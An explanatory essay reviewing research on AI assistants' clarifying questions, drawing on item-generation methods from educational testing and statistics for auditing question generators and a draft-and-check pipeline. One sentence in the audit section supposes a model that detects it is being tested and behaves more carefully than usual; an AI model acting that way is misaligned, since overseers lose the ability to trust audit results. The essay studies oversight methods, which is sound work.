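Vaguer instructions don't reliably produce more questions either. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) varied how much was missing from instructions for running and deploying software. Agents asked more often as the target of an action became less clear. But as the user's intention was made vaguer in steps, one agent built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku asked in 30%, 34%, 63% and then 50% of runs. An agent told almost nothing about what the user wants may pick an interpretation and carry on.

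The software around the model also seems to affect how often it asks questions. One OpenAI coding model asked about three times as often in OpenAI's Codex software as in another program, OpenCode. The paper's tentative explanation is that Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user. If so, a company could change how often its assistant asks without changing the model.

*CONTRA* (2026), which proposes a method for choosing clarifying questions in coding, warns that agents left to decide for themselves often miss necessary ones. Simply telling them to ask more is a poor remedy. *Asking What Matters* found that as the number of questions grew, the burden on users increased and performance often levelled off or fell.

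### What the person understood

None of these studies directly measured whether people understood a generated question as intended. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the people who rated clarity read questions addressed to somebody else, so GPT-4o's average of 5.1 out of 6 means only that the questions looked clear to those readers.

Participants' behaviour gives only indirect clues to faults in the questions. In the experiment by Guven and colleagues, people used the skip button only when an AI interviewed them. They may have found some questions confusing, but the AI also asked more than twice as many questions, and skipping a machine's question may feel less rude. People can also hide their reactions. Human participants in *InterviewPlayground* who disliked a sensitive question often kept quiet during the interview and left a note afterwards, whereas simulated participants tended to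 object openly.

Simulated users are an even bigger limitation in research on assistants. *LHAW* gave its simulated user the complete original task and the missing details, and told it to answer only questions about those details. A busy manager has no such notes. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests GPT-6 Astra and eight other models on 100 software projects with incomplete requirements. By default, GPT-5.6 Luna both plays the client and judges the results. Two language models may well agree on a meaning of "outdated" that the manager doesn't share.

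Conrad and Schober could measure misunderstanding because they knew what was on their fictional floor plans. A similar experiment could give managers a fictional customer database and let an assistant ask them its own questions about tidying it. Before the assistant deleted anything, each manager would mark the records they expected it to delete. The researchers could then count the records the assistant chose that the manager had not marked.

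## Can the AI be limited to kinds of question that have been tested?

Makers of educational tests face a similar problem. Computerised exams need a steady supply of new questions, because candidates who have seen the old ones have an advantage. *Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items* (Gierl and Lai, 2013) combines two published estimates to work out the cost. An important 40-question exam that adapts to each candidate and runs twice a year needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and a question written by a person costs $1,500 to $2,500, so the bank costs at least $3 million to $5 million.

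Test makers can test a kind of question once and then have a computer produce individual questions of that kind, sometimes during the exam. Nobody has tried out the exact question a candidate gets, but the test makers know how people do on questions of that kind.

### Templates for test questions

Test makers call a question an "item" and call a template that produces questions an "item model". Most of the wording in an item model stays the same, and a program fills in the variable parts. Gierl and Lai's main example is a surgical question about hernias, with one variable number (the patient's age) and six variable phrases, such as the location of the pain. The program can't fill these in independently, because each value has to fit the others.

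Bejar, Lawless and colleagues (2003), in *A Feasibility Study of On-the-Fly Item Generation in Adaptive Testing*, give a simpler example from the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American admissions test for graduate study. The candidate learns that 1 centimetre on a map represents 30 kilometres, and has to say which is greater:

- Quantity A: the distance on the map between two cities 2,000 kilometres apart.
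- Quantity B: 60 centimetres.

In the item model, the program can switch to inches and miles, set the scale to 30, 60 or 90, and put the cities 2,000 or 4,000 apart. It then calculates quantity B by dividing the real distance by the scale and rounding down to a multiple of ten, so A is always the right answer. If the two units change together, the template produces 12 questions.

These 12 questions may not be equally hard. In ten of them, A is 11% greater than B. But when the cities are 4,000 apart and the scale is 30, A is 133.3 and B is 130, a difference of less than 3%. A candidate who estimates instead of calculating could easily get that question wrong.

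### From one question to a family

Before test makers use an ordinary item, they calibrate it, which means that they estimate its difficulty from many candidates' answers. In the simplest statistical model, a candidate with ability *θ* answers an item of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *θ*)).

A candidate whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The GRE used a fuller model, which also accounted for guessing and for how sharply an item separates strong candidates from weak ones.

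If the program made the item a second ago, nobody has answered it yet, so there is no estimate of *b*. Glas and van der Linden, in *Computerized adaptive testing with item cloning*, deal with this by calibrating the family of items that come from one template. In the simple model, this means treating the new item's difficulty as a random draw:

*b* = *μ* + *e*.

Here *μ* is the family's average difficulty, and *e* is the difference between this item's difficulty and that average. The standard deviation of *e*, called *τ*, measures how much difficulty varies within the family. Statisticians can estimate *μ* and *τ* from answers to a sample of the family's items. To predict how a candidate will do on a new item, they average *P* over all the difficulties the family might produce. *An Application of a Bayesian Hierarchical Model for Item Family Calibration* (Sinharay, Johnson and Williamson,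 2003) calls this average the family expected response function.

Suppose a family produces items of difficulty −1, 0 and 1 equally often, which is a wide spread. A candidate with an ability of 1 has an 88.1%, 73.1% or 50% chance of answering correctly, or 70.4% on average. The table compares this candidate with a weaker one:

| | Item known to have difficulty 0 | Random item from the family |
|---|---|---|
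| Stronger candidate (*θ* = 1) | 73.1% | 70.4% |
| Weaker candidate (*θ* = −1) | 26.9% | 29.6% |
| Difference | 46.2 points | 40.8 points |

The difference is smaller for the random item, so a right answer is weaker evidence that the candidate is strong. For a candidate with an ability of 0, each answer carries about 26% less information. If every item in a 28-item test came from a different family like this one, the standard error of the candidate's score would be 0.44 instead of 0.38. The test would need about 38 items in total to bring the standard error back to 0.38.

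### How well the templates worked

Bejar and colleagues started from 408 items in the GRE's practice software and turned 147 of them into templates, called item models. They left out some kinds, such as sets of questions about interpreting data, partly because making the generated versions credible would have taken a lot of work. Specialists wrote sample items by hand from each template and rejected templates whose items seemed to vary too much in difficulty.

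The researchers first simulated tests in which the variance of difficulty within families was 0.023, 0.237 or 0.337. None of these variances made scores too high or too low on average. Scores were almost as precise with the smallest variance as with none, but noticeably less precise with the other two. The researchers considered this fortunate, because a longer test can make up for lost precision, whereas bias is harder to correct.

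They then gave a real adaptive test to paid volunteers who had already taken the GRE, and got usable results from 243 of them. Each person answered 28 items, 14 to 21 of which the computer generated during the test. Their scores correlated at 0.87 with their earlier GRE scores, about as high as the correlation between two attempts at the GRE itself. The volunteers also took one of three versions of a second test, all made from the same 20 templates. The difficulties of matching items correlated at 0.80 to 0.88 between versions, and people spent similar amounts of time on them.

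This is good evidence that generated items can rank candidates properly, but weaker evidence that family calibration works. The researchers had too little data to estimate the spread within each family, so they used the original items' difficulties and assumed the largest spread from the simulation. The volunteers were also unusually able, with an average GRE score of 718 against 565 for all candidates.

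Later results are mixed. Chen, Zilles and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of discrete and continuous parameter variation on difficulty*, studied more than 300 templates from four university science and engineering courses. For most templates, the values that the computer filled in made no significant difference to how hard the problem was.

A much larger study, of 35,058 schoolchildren in Luxembourg, found that apparently harmless changes to a question can affect its difficulty. Sonnleitner, Bernard and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory-Grounded Automatic Item Generation*, used 48 templates to produce 612 picture-based maths questions for the country's school monitoring programme. They sorted the variable parts into "radicals", which they expected to affect difficulty, and "incidentals", which they expected not to. Radicals explained most of the differences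 in difficulty. But the everyday scenes in the pictures, which they had classed as incidentals and screened for cultural bias, also affected difficulty, especially for the youngest children. Some effects differed by cultural background, regardless of how well the children knew the language.

Sonnleitner and colleagues add that when test makers simply vary a proven question, the resulting questions have often differed in difficulty. An expert's opinion that a change is harmless is therefore a reasonable guess that still needs testing.

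### Questions without right answers

A manager's answer about customer records can't be correct or incorrect in the way that an answer about a map can, so *P* and *b* have no direct equivalent. But researchers could measure misunderstanding instead, using the fictional-database experiment suggested earlier. If they repeated the experiment with many versions of one template, they could estimate the average rate of misunderstanding and how much it varies between versions.

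Such a test would need many people, but the template can be used to write questions for thousands. If 5,000 managers get questions from it, *N* in the earlier cost calculation goes back up from 1 to 5,000.

Variation among questions in the same family is a bigger problem for an assistant than for an exam. An exam candidate who gets one unusually hard item will probably also get an unusually easy one, and over 28 items the differences mostly cancel out. The manager may get only one question before the assistant deletes anything, so there may be no better version to offset a bad one. An assistant's developers should worry about the worst versions as well as the average.

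### The customer-records question as a template

As a template, the question to the manager might look like this, with the variable parts in capitals:

"I found NUMBER customers who RULE. Here is the list. Should I delete their records permanently, move them to the archive, where you can restore them for PERIOD, leave them where they are, or do something else?"

The program would fill it in as follows:

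- NUMBER is a count of the matching customers.
- RULE is one of three phrases: "have placed no order since" a given date, "have an email address that no longer works" or "appear more than once in the database".
- PERIOD comes from the archive's settings. If the company has no archive, the program drops that option.

This fixes the faults that expert review found in the original. It drops "outdated" and "remove", offers archiving, and doesn't make deletion sound better than the alternatives. The AI should supply only the variable parts, and ordinary software should put the sentence together. Telling the AI to follow the template would be less reliable. InterviewBot often asked two questions at a time, even though its developers had told it to ask one.

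The template has six main versions, since it has three rules and each can apply with or without an archive. If each version needed the 60 hours of testing assumed for the fixed question, the total would be 360 hours, or a little over four minutes per manager. If a fault would waste 500 hours across 5,000 managers, as assumed earlier, the tests would be worthwhile only if the repair had more than a 72% chance of working. Showing each volunteer several versions would take less time. The researchers would also have to check that the supposed incidentals make no difference. For example, a manager may read a list of 12 customers but not one of 12,000.

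The rule about duplicates shows why testing one version isn't enough. "I found 80 customers who appear more than once in the database" is clear, but "delete their records permanently" could mean the extra copies or every copy. Suppose this version misleads 32% of managers, each of the others misleads 2%, and one question in ten is about duplicates. The family's average is then 5%, which sounds acceptable and hides the faulty version. The template needs separate wording for duplicates.

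Even a well-tested template can produce a false statement. In the map question, the program calculates quantity B from the other numbers, so the intended answer is always right. But in the records question, tests of the wording won't show whether the assistant miscounted the customers, or whether the archive keeps records for 30 days despite a 90-day setting.

The designers also cannot anticipate every situation. Customers with subscriptions that renew automatically may place no orders for years, even though they pay every month. The accounts department may need some of the old records for a tax inspection. Or the manager may only want to reduce the cost of the company's mailing software, and the assistant could do that by taking people off the mailing list and leaving their records alone. The option "do something else" lets the manager explain any of these situations, but only if the manager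 thinks of it.

### From fixed wording to free composition

A template is one of several ways to restrict an AI's questions. Each row in the table gives the AI more freedom than the one above:

| Restriction | What the AI chooses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wording | Whether and when to ask, unless software decides | "Permanently delete the records on this list? You will not be able to restore them." |
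| Template | Which template to use and how to fill it in | "I found NUMBER customers who RULE…" |
| Topic guide | The wording of questions on required topics | Find out who still uses the old records |
| Free composition | Topics and wording | Whatever seems useful |

Fixed wording makes most sense for decisions that recur in the same form and where mistakes are serious, such as permanent deletions and large payments. Researchers can use all the ordinary pretests on these questions. The company can also build the question into its software, so that the delete command won't run until the manager has answered. The assistant then can't skip the question or add a sales pitch to it, though it still chooses which records to put on the list.

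A topic guide gives the AI much more freedom. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had an AI interview 46 adults about their personalities and values. The prompt set ten topics, such as stress and coping. For each participant, the AI wrote a new question on every topic, then asked three to five follow-ups based on the answers.

To check whether the AI kept to the topics, the researchers used a language model to turn each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They measured how similar the lists were on a scale where 1 is the most similar and numbers near 0 mean the lists have little in common. The average similarity was 0.61 for questions on the same topic and 0.34 for questions on different topics. For 41 of the 44 participants in this analysis, an automatic classifier matched all ten questions to the right topics.

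The AI therefore seems to have followed the guide well. But the maker of the first model withdrew it between two rounds of interviews, and the researchers had to switch to a newer one. Questions on the same topic had a similarity of about 0.64 within each round but only 0.57 between rounds. The new model may have worded its questions differently even with the same prompt. A company that tests a topic guide with one model should probably repeat the tests when it changes models.

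A high similarity score doesn't prove that two questions mean the same thing to the person answering. "Should I delete the customers who haven't ordered since 2023?" and "Should I keep the customers who haven't ordered since 2023?" share a topic and nearly all their words, so they would probably score high, but a yes to one has the opposite effect of a yes to the other. The score also wouldn't show whether two managers who get the same question understand "customers" differently.

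People may also give different answers to questions that researchers consider equivalent. After their interviews, Su's participants answered 25 questions about dilemmas, including five pairs that presented the same trade-off in two ways. They took the same position on both questions in only 33% of pairs, which is little better than chance. This doesn't show that they misunderstood the questions, because some pairs put the trade-off in different settings, and a person can reasonably be patient about one kind of reward and impatient about another. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that two questions are interchangeable just because their author meant them to be.

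Su and colleagues also compared the AI's own follow-ups with four fixed ones, which 26 of the participants answered as well. Another AI model used the interviews to predict each person's answers to the dilemmas. It was right about 40% of the time with the AI's follow-ups and 39% with the fixed ones. It did about as well when it had no information about the person, so neither kind of follow-up seems to have helped, and the similar scores don't show that fixed questions are just as good. The model also guessed people's self-reported personality type, correctly for 17 of the 26 with the AI's follow-ups and 12 with the fixed ones. Freely worded questions may therefore have some advantage, but the sample is small.

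These results also suggest that a company couldn't just test one questionnaire about managers' general preferences, have every manager fill it in on the first day, and let the assistant infer the rest. The assistant would still have to ask about the customer records. An hour of questions about people's values didn't help a model predict their choices in particular dilemmas. In 85% of the wrong predictions that the researchers examined, an AI auditor found nothing in the interview that pointed to the person's actual choice over the alternatives.

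When an assistant composes questions freely, only the question generator can be tested in advance, not the wording. But an assistant doesn't need the same restriction throughout a conversation. It could use its own words to find out why the manager wants a tidier database and who else uses the records, then switch to a tested template or fixed wording before it changes anything. AI interviewers usually do the reverse and begin with the fixed question. If no template fits, the assistant could write its own question, and the software could limit the assistant to actions that the manager can undo.

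## How can a question generator be audited before it is used?

Developers can test an assistant that words its own questions by putting it in many situations and checking what it asks. This policy-level audit, like the calibration of an item family, uses a sample of questions to estimate what the rest will be like. But nobody can work out everything that a freely composing AI could ask, as the author of a template can for the template.

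An audit of the assistant that tidies customer databases might go like this:

1. Describe the situations in which the assistant should ask something.
2. Draw a sample of them.
3. Let the assistant write its questions.
4. Score the questions against a rubric, which is a written list of faults.
5. Estimate the fault rate for each type of question and each level of stakes.
6. Compare the rates with a pass mark chosen beforehand.
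7. Repeat the audit after any change to the model or its instructions.

The closest published examples come from research on AI interviewers, where researchers have tried out several of these steps.

### Choosing the situations

The developers first need to list what can vary. For the customer database, that might be six tasks (such as merging duplicates), four kinds of missing information, three levels of stakes and three kinds of manager, from one who set up the database to one who has never opened it. That already makes 216 combinations. The developers also need to know how common each one is, which is difficult before anyone has used the assistant. Records of similar requests to human staff would help.

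The list should include situations where the assistant ought to ask but might not, such as an order to "clean up the database" at a company where the accounts department still uses the old records.

Researchers have built such lists from earlier studies. For *SparkMe*, a Stanford University team turned workers' survey answers into 200 profiles of people to interview, covering their jobs, daily tasks and attitudes to AI. Ivey and colleagues took topics, interview guides and typical insights from three published interview studies. They left out hostile participants and people with mental or physical impairments, partly because such cases are complex, relatively rare and high-stakes. That limit is sensible for a research project, but a company should be wary of copying it, because a bad question can do the most harm in a rare, high-stakes case.

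### Who answers during the audit?

The assistant can write an opening question as soon as it has a situation, but someone has to answer its first nine questions before it can write the tenth. Developers can recruit people to answer, write the answers in advance, or have another AI play the manager.

*AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source platform that supports all three. Before launch, researchers can run trial interviews with scripted answers or with simulated respondents, whose backgrounds they can specify or randomise. They can check the wording and order of the questions, the separate parts of the system, and how it handles high-risk situations. Once real people take part, the platform can randomly assign them to different versions, as in a split-ballot experiment. Researchers can also have it ask the main questions word for word, so only the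 follow-ups need an audit.

Scripted answers are useful for comparing two versions of an assistant, since both get the same replies. But the answers may not fit if the assistant asks a question the script doesn't cover. Simulated respondents can answer any question, but they may not answer as people would.

Ivey and colleagues tested how much this matters. They gave each simulated participant a short biography, 200 invented memories and a low, medium or high level of each of six traits, including memory and understanding of questions. For each question the interviewer asked, the program retrieved the five most relevant memories and a language model wrote an answer. They ran their five AI interviewers on the same three topics with both the simulated participants and the 450 real people, which gave 15 pairs of results to compare.

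The correlation between simulated and real interviews was 0.98 for the number of leading questions, 0.85 for unclear questions and only 0.60 for how comfortable participants felt. For leading questions, it stayed between 0.93 and 0.98 across seven models that played the participants. All five interviewers used the same model, so the differences between them came from their instructions and the software around the model, which developers can change.

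A high correlation means that the simulation can be used to identify which interviewers ask more leading questions, but the rates it produces may still be wrong. If every interviewer asked half as many leading questions in the simulation as with real people, the correlation would still be perfect, but an assistant with twice the permitted fault rate could pass. The same AI judge scored both sets of interviews, so any fault it tends to overlook could be missing from both sets of scores. The researchers also based the mix of traits on what the human participants reported about themselves, which a developer wouldn't know before launch.

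Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* reports much less encouraging results. Pew had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answer nearly 300 of its survey questions in the role of American adults. The results differed from those of real respondents by 12 percentage points on average, and by more than 15 points on about 28% of questions.

Pew was testing whether simulated people hold the same opinions as the public, and an audit doesn't need that. It doesn't matter much if 60% of simulated managers want to delete old records when only 40% of real ones do, as long as both groups lead the assistant to ask the same sorts of questions. Three of Pew's other findings are more worrying for an audit:

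- Nearly half the questions had at least one answer that no simulated respondent chose. If no simulated manager ever says "leave them where they are", the audit won't include the assistant's follow-ups to that answer.
- Real people chose "not sure" about four times as often. An audit may therefore include too few conversations with a manager who doesn't know.
- The simulated respondents knew too much. On a question about the First Amendment to the US Constitution, 98% of them gave the right answer, compared with 52% of real adults. A simulated manager may likewise understand a technical term that would confuse a real one.

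Simulated users of AI agents have similar weaknesses. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote too uniformly and showed too little frustration or ambiguity, so the agents looked more successful than they were with people.

The instructions given to simulated people can also hide faults in the questions. *SparkMe* required them to acknowledge when a question was vague, and then either ask what it meant or state an assumption. A real manager who takes "outdated" to mean bounced email addresses may do neither. Ivey's simulated participants with low understanding are more lifelike, because they answer the literal question without checking what the interviewer meant. But the researchers decided in advance how these participants would misunderstand, so the simulation can't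 show how real people will misunderstand a new question.

There is little direct evidence on whether simulations can replace cognitive interviews. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) tested only whether simulated respondents can rank questions by the answers people will give, such as which will get the highest average, and not whether they can find comprehension problems. *More Parameters Than Populations* (2025), a literature review, mentions a study by Adhikari and colleagues that simulated cognitive interviews to adapt American survey questions for South Africa, and says the results showed both promise and pitfalls. For now, simulated respondents seem suitable for producing conversations to score and for comparing versions of an assistant, but they are a poor way to find out whether people understand its questions.

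Trials with real people also reveal faults in the system as a whole. In a pilot, Ivey's group found that participants could get stuck when an AI interviewer had nothing left to ask, so they gave every interviewer a way to end the conversation. AInterviewer has built-in testing tools, but it still repeated questions on the first day of Guven and colleagues' experiment, so such tools don't replace a few supervised conversations before the full launch.

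### Scoring the questions

The *SparkMe* rubric for leading questions has five levels. A question scores 1 if it adds content, an assumption or a judgement that suggests a particular answer, and the reply gives reason to doubt that it reflects the person's own experience. It scores 2 if it adds such material but the reply seems unaffected. The other three levels are for clean questions, from those that introduce a topic neutrally to those that use only the person's own ideas. The researchers found these three levels hard to tell apart and merged them, leaving a scale from 1 to 3.

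Scores on this rubric depend partly on how the person answers. The same leading question gets a 1 if the person goes along with it and a 2 if the person resists. A company that wants to know how its assistant words questions should probably score the question and the reply separately.

The researchers applied the rubric to interviews with 70 workers, half conducted by SparkMe and half by MimiTalk, another AI interviewer. With the 200 simulated interviewees, they had measured other things, mainly how many topics each system covered. A language model scored the questions, and the average was 2.958 for SparkMe and 2.973 for MimiTalk. Only two of SparkMe's questions and three of MimiTalk's got a 1, and the researchers concluded that leading questions were rare.

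These averages are less reassuring when converted to fault rates. SparkMe averaged 0.042 points below a perfect 3. A mildly leading question loses one point, so roughly 4% of SparkMe's questions were at least mildly leading, or one or two in a 40-question interview. For MimiTalk, the rate was a little under 3%.

The AI judge's scores are open to doubt. SparkMe asked one participant how learning to write prompts had changed their work with AI, and whether they had noticed particular challenges or benefits. The judge scored this 1, although the researchers thought it contained only mild guidance. The turn also asks more than one question, but the rubric doesn't score that.

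Five specialists in qualitative or human-centred research noticed more when they read 20 of the transcripts without knowing which system had held which interview. On a five-point scale for keeping the interviewer's own assumptions out, they gave SparkMe 3.75 and MimiTalk 4.20, a difference that could be due to chance. But they also commented that SparkMe's questions were sometimes wordy, multi-part or heavily framed. A rubric that covers one fault can give a good score to questions that have several others.

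For the customer database, a scorer might answer yes or no to these questions:

- Does the assistant ask for one decision at a time?
- Is everything that the question assumes true, according to the files?
- Does the question offer every reasonable option, including one that the manager can undo?
- Does it avoid giving reasons for only one option?
- Is this manager likely to know the answer?
- Has the manager not answered it already?

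Scorers need the files and the whole conversation for most of these. A rubric applied to one question at a time will also miss a slight bias that shows up only when developers compare the questions the assistant asks managers who want opposite things. Even for AI interviewers, researchers don't yet agree on what an evaluation should measure or how, according to Gårdhus and colleagues.

People can score a few hundred questions, while an automated reviewer can do a first pass over thousands. Its mistakes distort the fault rate, but developers can correct for them if they know how often it errs. Let *q* be the share of questions that the reviewer flags, *s* the share of truly faulty questions that it flags, and *f* the share of sound questions that it flags by mistake. The estimated fault rate is then

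(*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

If the reviewer flags 6% of questions, catches 70% of the faulty ones (*s*) and wrongly flags 3% of the sound ones (*f*), the estimated share of faulty questions is (0.06 − 0.03) / (0.70 − 0.03), or about 4.5%. To find *s* and *f*, people have to score some of the questions themselves, including ones that the reviewer passed.

### What a clean sample proves

If careful reviewers score 300 questions and find no faults, the true fault rate may still be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance that *n* questions are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a fault rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean questions is 4.9%. Higher rates make a clean sample even less likely, so statisticians treat 1% as the upper limit with 95% confidence.

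For other sample sizes, the limit is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this rule to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication, but only for samples of more than 30.

If an assistant asks each manager 20 questions a day, a fault rate of 1% means one faulty question per manager every five days, or 1,000 a day across 5,000 managers. Finding no faults in a sample of 300 questions is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds.

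The rule requires the events to be independent and equally likely, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook. Questions from the same conversation are not independent, because an assistant that misunderstands the task at the start may ask several bad questions in a row. The formula used earlier for interviewers, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, roughly estimates the effect. If the 300 questions come from 15 conversations of 20 questions each, and *ρ* is 0.1, the factor is 2.9. The sample is then equivalent to about 103 independent questions, and the limit rises from 1% to 2.9%. Developers can avoid this by running 300 conversations and scoring one randomly chosen question from each.

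The limit on the fault rate holds even if some situations produce faults more often than others, provided the developers draw situations at random from the mix that the assistant will meet in real use. Each draw then has the same chance of producing a fault, and the limit applies to the average over that mix. It doesn't cover situations outside the mix. Suppose the developers forgot about customers with subscriptions, who account for 5% of the questions in real use. If every one of those questions were faulty, the overall rate could be almost 6% even though the sample had no faults. The limit would also fail if the model detected that it was being tested and worded its questions more carefully than usual.

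### Stakes and the pass mark

A random sample contains few of the rare questions that matter most. If one question in 50 concerns permanent deletion, a sample of 300 will include about six. Even if all six have no faults, the fault rate for deletion questions could be as high as 39%. (The 3/*n* shortcut would give 50%, but it doesn't work for samples this small.) The developers should therefore draw a separate sample of deletion situations.

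They then have to weight the results by how often each kind of question comes up in real use. Suppose they score 300 routine questions and 300 deletion questions, and find fault rates of 2% and 10%. The fault rate across all 600 questions is 6%, but in real use it would be about 2.2%, because only one question in 50 is about deletion.

The overall rate is still a poor measure of harm. If a faulty routine question wastes a minute and a faulty deletion question wastes an hour, then over 1,000 questions, routine faults will waste about 20 minutes and deletion faults about 120. Deletion questions would cause 86% of the wasted time, although they make up 2% of the questions. This is a good reason to set a separate pass mark for each level of stakes.

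Developers also need to decide how many faults a sample may contain. The strictest rule is to allow none, but it often rejects good assistants. The table shows how many questions the developers need to score to be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 1%, and how often an assistant with a true rate of only 0.25% would pass:

| Faults allowed | Questions needed | Chance that the good assistant passes |
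|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 47% |
| 1 | 475 | 67% |
| 2 | 630 | 79% |
| 3 | 775 | 87% |

With 300 questions, even an assistant four times better than required fails the audit more often than it passes. A larger sample takes more work to check but reduces the time wasted on unnecessary repairs.

A pass mark of 1% may be too lenient for deletions. A manager who gets 20 questions a day over 250 working days gets 5,000 a year, 100 of them about deletion. At a 1% fault rate, each manager would get one bad deletion question a year, and all the managers together would get 5,000. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, reviewers would have to score 3,000 deletion questions without finding a fault. At two minutes per question, that takes 100 hours, compared with 10 hours for the 300 questions needed at 1%. The company may well find it cheaper to give the assistant a tested template for deletions and audit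 only the rest of its questions.

### After a change

An audit applies only to the combination of model, instructions, settings and software that was tested. *SparkMe* compared AI interviewers using two models, which also played the interviewees. One interviewer, StorySage, scored 0.64 out of 1 for covering the planned topics with the first model and 0.92 with the second. The SparkMe interviewer scored 0.98 with both. These scores measure coverage, not faults, but they show that changing the model can greatly affect one system and barely affect another. Developers can't tell how a change will affect their own system without repeating the test.

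An audit is easier to repeat if the developers control the model. AInterviewer can use models stored on the researchers' own computers, and Gårdhus and colleagues designed it so that users can share the exact configuration of a study, including the prompts. If developers rent a model, the provider may withdraw it, as happened to Su and colleagues between two rounds of interviews.

A small audit can easily miss a change for the worse. If an update doubles the fault rate from 2% to 4%, separate samples of 300 questions before and after have only about a 30% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. The developers would need about 1,140 questions in each sample to raise that chance to 80%. Testing both versions on the same situations should reduce the number of questions needed, because differences between situations then affect both versions equally.

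If developers keep correcting the instructions until the assistant does well in the same 300 situations, they learn little about how it will do in others, so they should keep some situations back for the final test. Even fresh samples can mislead if the developers try again after each failure. An assistant with a true fault rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of producing 300 clean questions in one attempt, but about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten. A company that reports a passed audit should also report how many audits its assistant failed.

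### Cognitive interviews on generated questions

Reviewers with a rubric can't tell whether a manager would understand a question. To find out, researchers can test a sample of the assistant's questions in cognitive interviews. Volunteers need context to understand these questions, so the researchers could have each volunteer ask the assistant to tidy the fictional customer database suggested earlier.

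When the assistant asks a question, the researcher pauses the conversation before the volunteer sees what happens next. In an ordinary cognitive interview, the researcher can prepare probes about particular words, but here nobody knows the words in advance, so the probes have to work for any question: "What is the assistant asking you to decide?", "What will happen if you say yes?" and "What else could you have chosen?" The researcher can then compare the answers with what the assistant was going to do.

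Researchers also have to choose between testing more questions and having more people read each one. Suppose they can collect 60 readings, each being one person's interpretation of one question. They could have 15 people read each of four questions, or one person read each of 60. Fifteen readers have a 96% chance of revealing a misunderstanding that affects one person in five, whereas one reader has a 20% chance. But the first plan tests only four questions, which the assistant may never ask again.

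For an audit, it makes more sense to collect one reading of each of 60 questions. If 12 of the 60 readings are wrong, the estimated rate of misunderstanding is 20%, with a margin of error of about 10 points. This rate depends on both the question generator and the readers, and it can't show whether a particular mistake came from a careless reader or a bad question. The researchers should therefore give the 12 misread questions to several more people. The volunteers should also resemble the managers who will use the assistant, because database experts might misread far fewer questions.

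Researchers can use the sample to estimate the average rate of misunderstanding for other questions asked in similar situations, and they may also find a pattern. If five of the 12 misreadings involve the word "archive", for example, the assistant's other questions about archiving probably confuse people too, and the developers can instruct it to explain what archiving does. But any unsampled question could still be unclear, even if most of the sampled ones were clear. If all 60 readings were correct, the upper limit on the rate of misunderstanding would still be 5%.

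Researchers who revise a survey question can see exactly which words they have replaced, but a new instruction to a question generator can affect its questions in unintended ways. An assistant told to explain archiving may write longer questions, or explain the benefits of archiving and leave out the drawbacks. The developers therefore need to score a new sample and hold more interviews before they can say that the repair worked.

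## Can each question be checked before it is asked?

An audit estimates how many of an assistant's questions will be faulty, but it doesn't stop the next faulty one from reaching the manager. Developers can add a check that might stop it. The assistant drafts a question, a second process compares the draft with a checklist, and the manager sees the question only if it passes. The check also covers situations that the developers forgot to include in the audit.

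### Draft, check, ask

The second process, or checker, can be another language model, the same model with different instructions, ordinary software or a person. With the customer-records question, it might work like this:

1. The assistant drafts "Shall I remove the outdated records so that the database stays accurate?"
2. The checker gets the draft, the conversation, the files and the command that the assistant plans to run. It finds the vague words and the slant towards yes that expert review found, and sees from the command and the files that "remove" means permanent deletion and that archiving is missing from the options.
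3. The assistant rewrites the question: "I found 1,140 customers who have placed no order since 1 January 2023. Should I delete their records permanently, move them to the archive or leave them where they are?"
4. The checker compares the new draft with the files and finds that 60 of these customers pay for a subscription that renews automatically, so it sends the question back.
5. The assistant takes the 60 customers off the list, the question passes, and the manager sees it.

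The checker needs to know the planned command because a clear question can still misdescribe what the assistant will do next. If the manager agrees to archive the records and the assistant then runs a delete command, clearer wording would not have prevented the mistake.

The checker can also block a question, for example because the manager said ten minutes ago that nobody should delete anything. The assistant must not treat a blocked question as permission to go ahead. Developers should limit the number of rewrites, or the two processes could pass a draft back and forth indefinitely. After two failed attempts, say, the software could switch to a tested template or leave the records alone.

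Ordinary software can do some of the checking. It can count question marks, or check that the number of customers in the question matches the number on the list. These checks are fast and give the same result every time, but the developers need a person or a language model to judge whether "outdated" is vague.

### How well language models review questions

Sturgis, Roberts and Robinson (2026), in *LLMs for survey pretesting*, planted faults in 20 survey questions and added seven control questions from the European Social Survey, a long-running academic survey. They had language models check the questions either by simulating cognitive interviews, with three different sets of instructions, or by reviewing the questions as an expert would. The best combination, a simulated interview with detailed guidance, found 75% of the planted faults with what the researchers call a small false positive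 rate.

Both results are uncertain because the test was small. If each question had one planted fault, 75% means 15 out of 20, and the true detection rate could be from about 51 to 91%. A checker that raised no false alarms on the seven controls might still wrongly flag up to 35% of sound questions in general.

The results also depended on the model and its instructions. Detailed instructions that worked well with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, worked poorly with the commercial model. The open-weight models found more faults, but they were much worse at telling flawed questions from good ones. A high detection rate says little about how good a checker is unless the false alarm rate is also known, because a checker that flags every question will catch every fault.

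A second paper from the same research programme gives much lower figures. Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues (2026), in *Survey question evaluation at scale*, had GPT-4 apply Willis and Lessler's checklist to 118 questions that master's students had drafted for a course. The students had already reviewed their own questions with the same checklist, and an expert with over 20 years' experience reviewed them all again. The table compares the results:

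| | GPT-4 | Students | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults flagged per question | 3.5 | 6.3 | 12.1 |
| Share of the expert's flags that they also raised | 22% | 37% | – |
| Share of their own flags that the expert didn't raise | 25% | 31% | – |

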